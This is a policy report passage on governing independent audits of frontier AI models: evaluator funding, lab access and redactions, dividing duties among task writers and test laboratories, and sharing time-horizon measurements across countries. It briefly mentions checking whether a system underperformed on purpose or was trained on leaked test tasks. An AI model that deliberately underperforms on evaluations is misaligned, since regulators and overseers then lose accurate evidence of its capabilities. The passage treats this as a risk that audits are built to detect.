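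Anthropic's draft bill would let labs pay evaluators directly as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Hashim objects that evaluators could certify themselves and Commerce could never set standards for them, whereas the FRONTIER Act has licensing. Charlie Bullock of the legal institute LawAI expects auditors to compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the bill's wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

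Even when an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on the result, the evaluator still hopes to be hired again, and firms near a ceiling would hire whichever evaluator tends to report the shortest horizons. From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to commission independent audits, which raises the same problem unless the state controls who qualifies. AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, has suggested a rule that auditees "can pay but not select", or funding audits from a common pool of industry money.

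Pooled funding would suit a task suite, because one suite serves every firm. If the suite cost $24 million a year and covered six developers, equal shares would be $4 million each, or 0.8% of revenue for a firm with the $500 million that triggers the Illinois audits. If the developers had $100 billion of revenue between them and paid in proportion to it, that firm would owe only $120,000. The regulator would collect the money, so no firm could threaten to withhold it from the custodian.

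### What firms let evaluators see in 2026

Firms also influence evaluators through access. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders work in their offices, on terms that varied a good deal.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

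Anthropic had a wider right to remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, without payment.

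Earlier redactions had mattered much less. METR (2026) counted five in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that publishing the material would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that no redaction was important to its conclusions except where noted. The November redactions concerned how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which is commercially valuable information and close to what a time-horizon law would regulate. Redactions may therefore be heaviest where a regulator most needs the evidence.

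OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms that two of them describe differ in detail:

| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks | Four months, with six staff |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for non-public information | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
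| Other limits on publishing | No results about internal-only models | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays no fee, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted findings. Apollo's terms come from its own account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz also relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A custodian's contract should forbid it from negotiating a sale to an AI developer.

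OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two assessors seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen.

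Within weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about the assessment's scope. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Nightingale's researchers think Apollo may be unable to reach a definite finding, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). Still, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists the right to explain its limits publicly as an essential term, and without that right the dispute might never have become public.

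A time-horizon measurement requires less from a firm than these assessments did, because the custodian brings its own tasks and needs only the finished model. But checking whether a system underperformed on purpose, or was trained on leaked tasks, requires training records and conversations with employees. The custodian should have a statutory right to both, because under a private agreement the firm can stop cooperating when the findings become awkward. A judge or the appeals panel should settle disputes over redactions.

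### Splitting the roles

Several bodies can share the work. In the enclave pilot, MLCommons supplied the prompts, AVERI ran the test and graded the answers, and Google hosted the model. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. A regulator would have to publish one, but this division of work is a good starting point.

For a binding suite, the agency could own the tasks and the specification, and several contractors could each write part of a form, so that none knew the whole form. An accredited laboratory chosen at random would run the measurement. The writers would never run the tests, so they couldn't see which firm had failed on their tasks, and the laboratory would have no reason to defend a bad task. A separate panel would hear appeals. California's adviser both wrote exam questions and judged their quality, which is a good argument for this separation.

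Splitting the roles has drawbacks, because each handover gives someone new a copy of the tasks and each body can blame another for a mistake. The law should therefore make the agency liable to the firm for every error, whoever made it. The agency could then recover any compensation it paid from its contractors.

### A firm measured in several countries

A developer that sells worldwide could face a different suite in each market. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that a model has had proper safety testing before they allow its deployment. If each government builds its own suite, a developer will get conflicting results by chance alone.

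Suppose the US, the UK and the EU each set a 20-hour limit and each measure a system on their own 60 tasks. If the system would average 16 hours over all possible task suites, it has about a one-in-five chance of exceeding the limit in any one place, but nearly an even chance of exceeding it in at least one. If each regulator acted only on a measurement above 30 hours, the chance that at least one would act would fall to about 2%. If the three instead averaged their results and all accepted the average, it would exceed 20 hours about 6% of the time.

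Countries can share a measurement while setting different limits. About 40 US jurisdictions use the Uniform Bar Examination, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners writes. Candidates can transfer their scores between jurisdictions, though each set its own pass mark in 2025, from 260 to 270 out of 400. Similarly, a horizon of 24 hours could require a firm to file a report in one country and withdraw its system in another. The firm would need only one test to learn its obligations in every country that used the measurement.

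Sharing the tasks themselves is riskier. If a court in one country ordered the custodian to show a firm the tasks, no other country could safely use them on that firm again, and a records request could make them public. A better plan is for each country to write its own tasks to a common specification and keep them at home. If three countries wrote 20 tasks each, each country would know only its own 20 of the 60.

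This also limits the damage if one government favours its national champion. Suppose a firm learns one country's 20 tasks and trains its system to pass only 5 of them, while it passes 20 of the other 40. The measured horizon would fall from 20 hours to about 13.6 hours, using this report's slope (b = 0.6). But the system would have passed 25% of that country's tasks and 50% of the others, a gap of two standard errors, which is enough to justify a closer look.

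If countries do want a single shared store, they can encrypt it and divide the key so that any two of three must cooperate to open it. This method, called secret sharing, makes the key the value of a straight line at x = 0. For example, a key of 7 could use the line 7 + 5x, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The three countries each get one value, at x = 1, 2 and 3, and these values are 1, 6 and 0. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key, while one point alone fits every possible key equally well. Real systems use much larger numbers. A country that quarrelled with the other two could neither open the store alone nor stop them from using it. But secret sharing protects the tasks only in storage, and whoever decrypts them to run a test can still copy them.

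Joint bodies also depend on governments paying their share. The World Anti-Doping Agency gets half its core funding from governments and half from the Olympic movement. The US withheld its 2024 contribution of about $3.6 million in a dispute over how the agency handled Chinese swimmers' positive tests. A joint custodian would have the same problem with any country whose firm had just failed a test, so the members should pay several years in advance.
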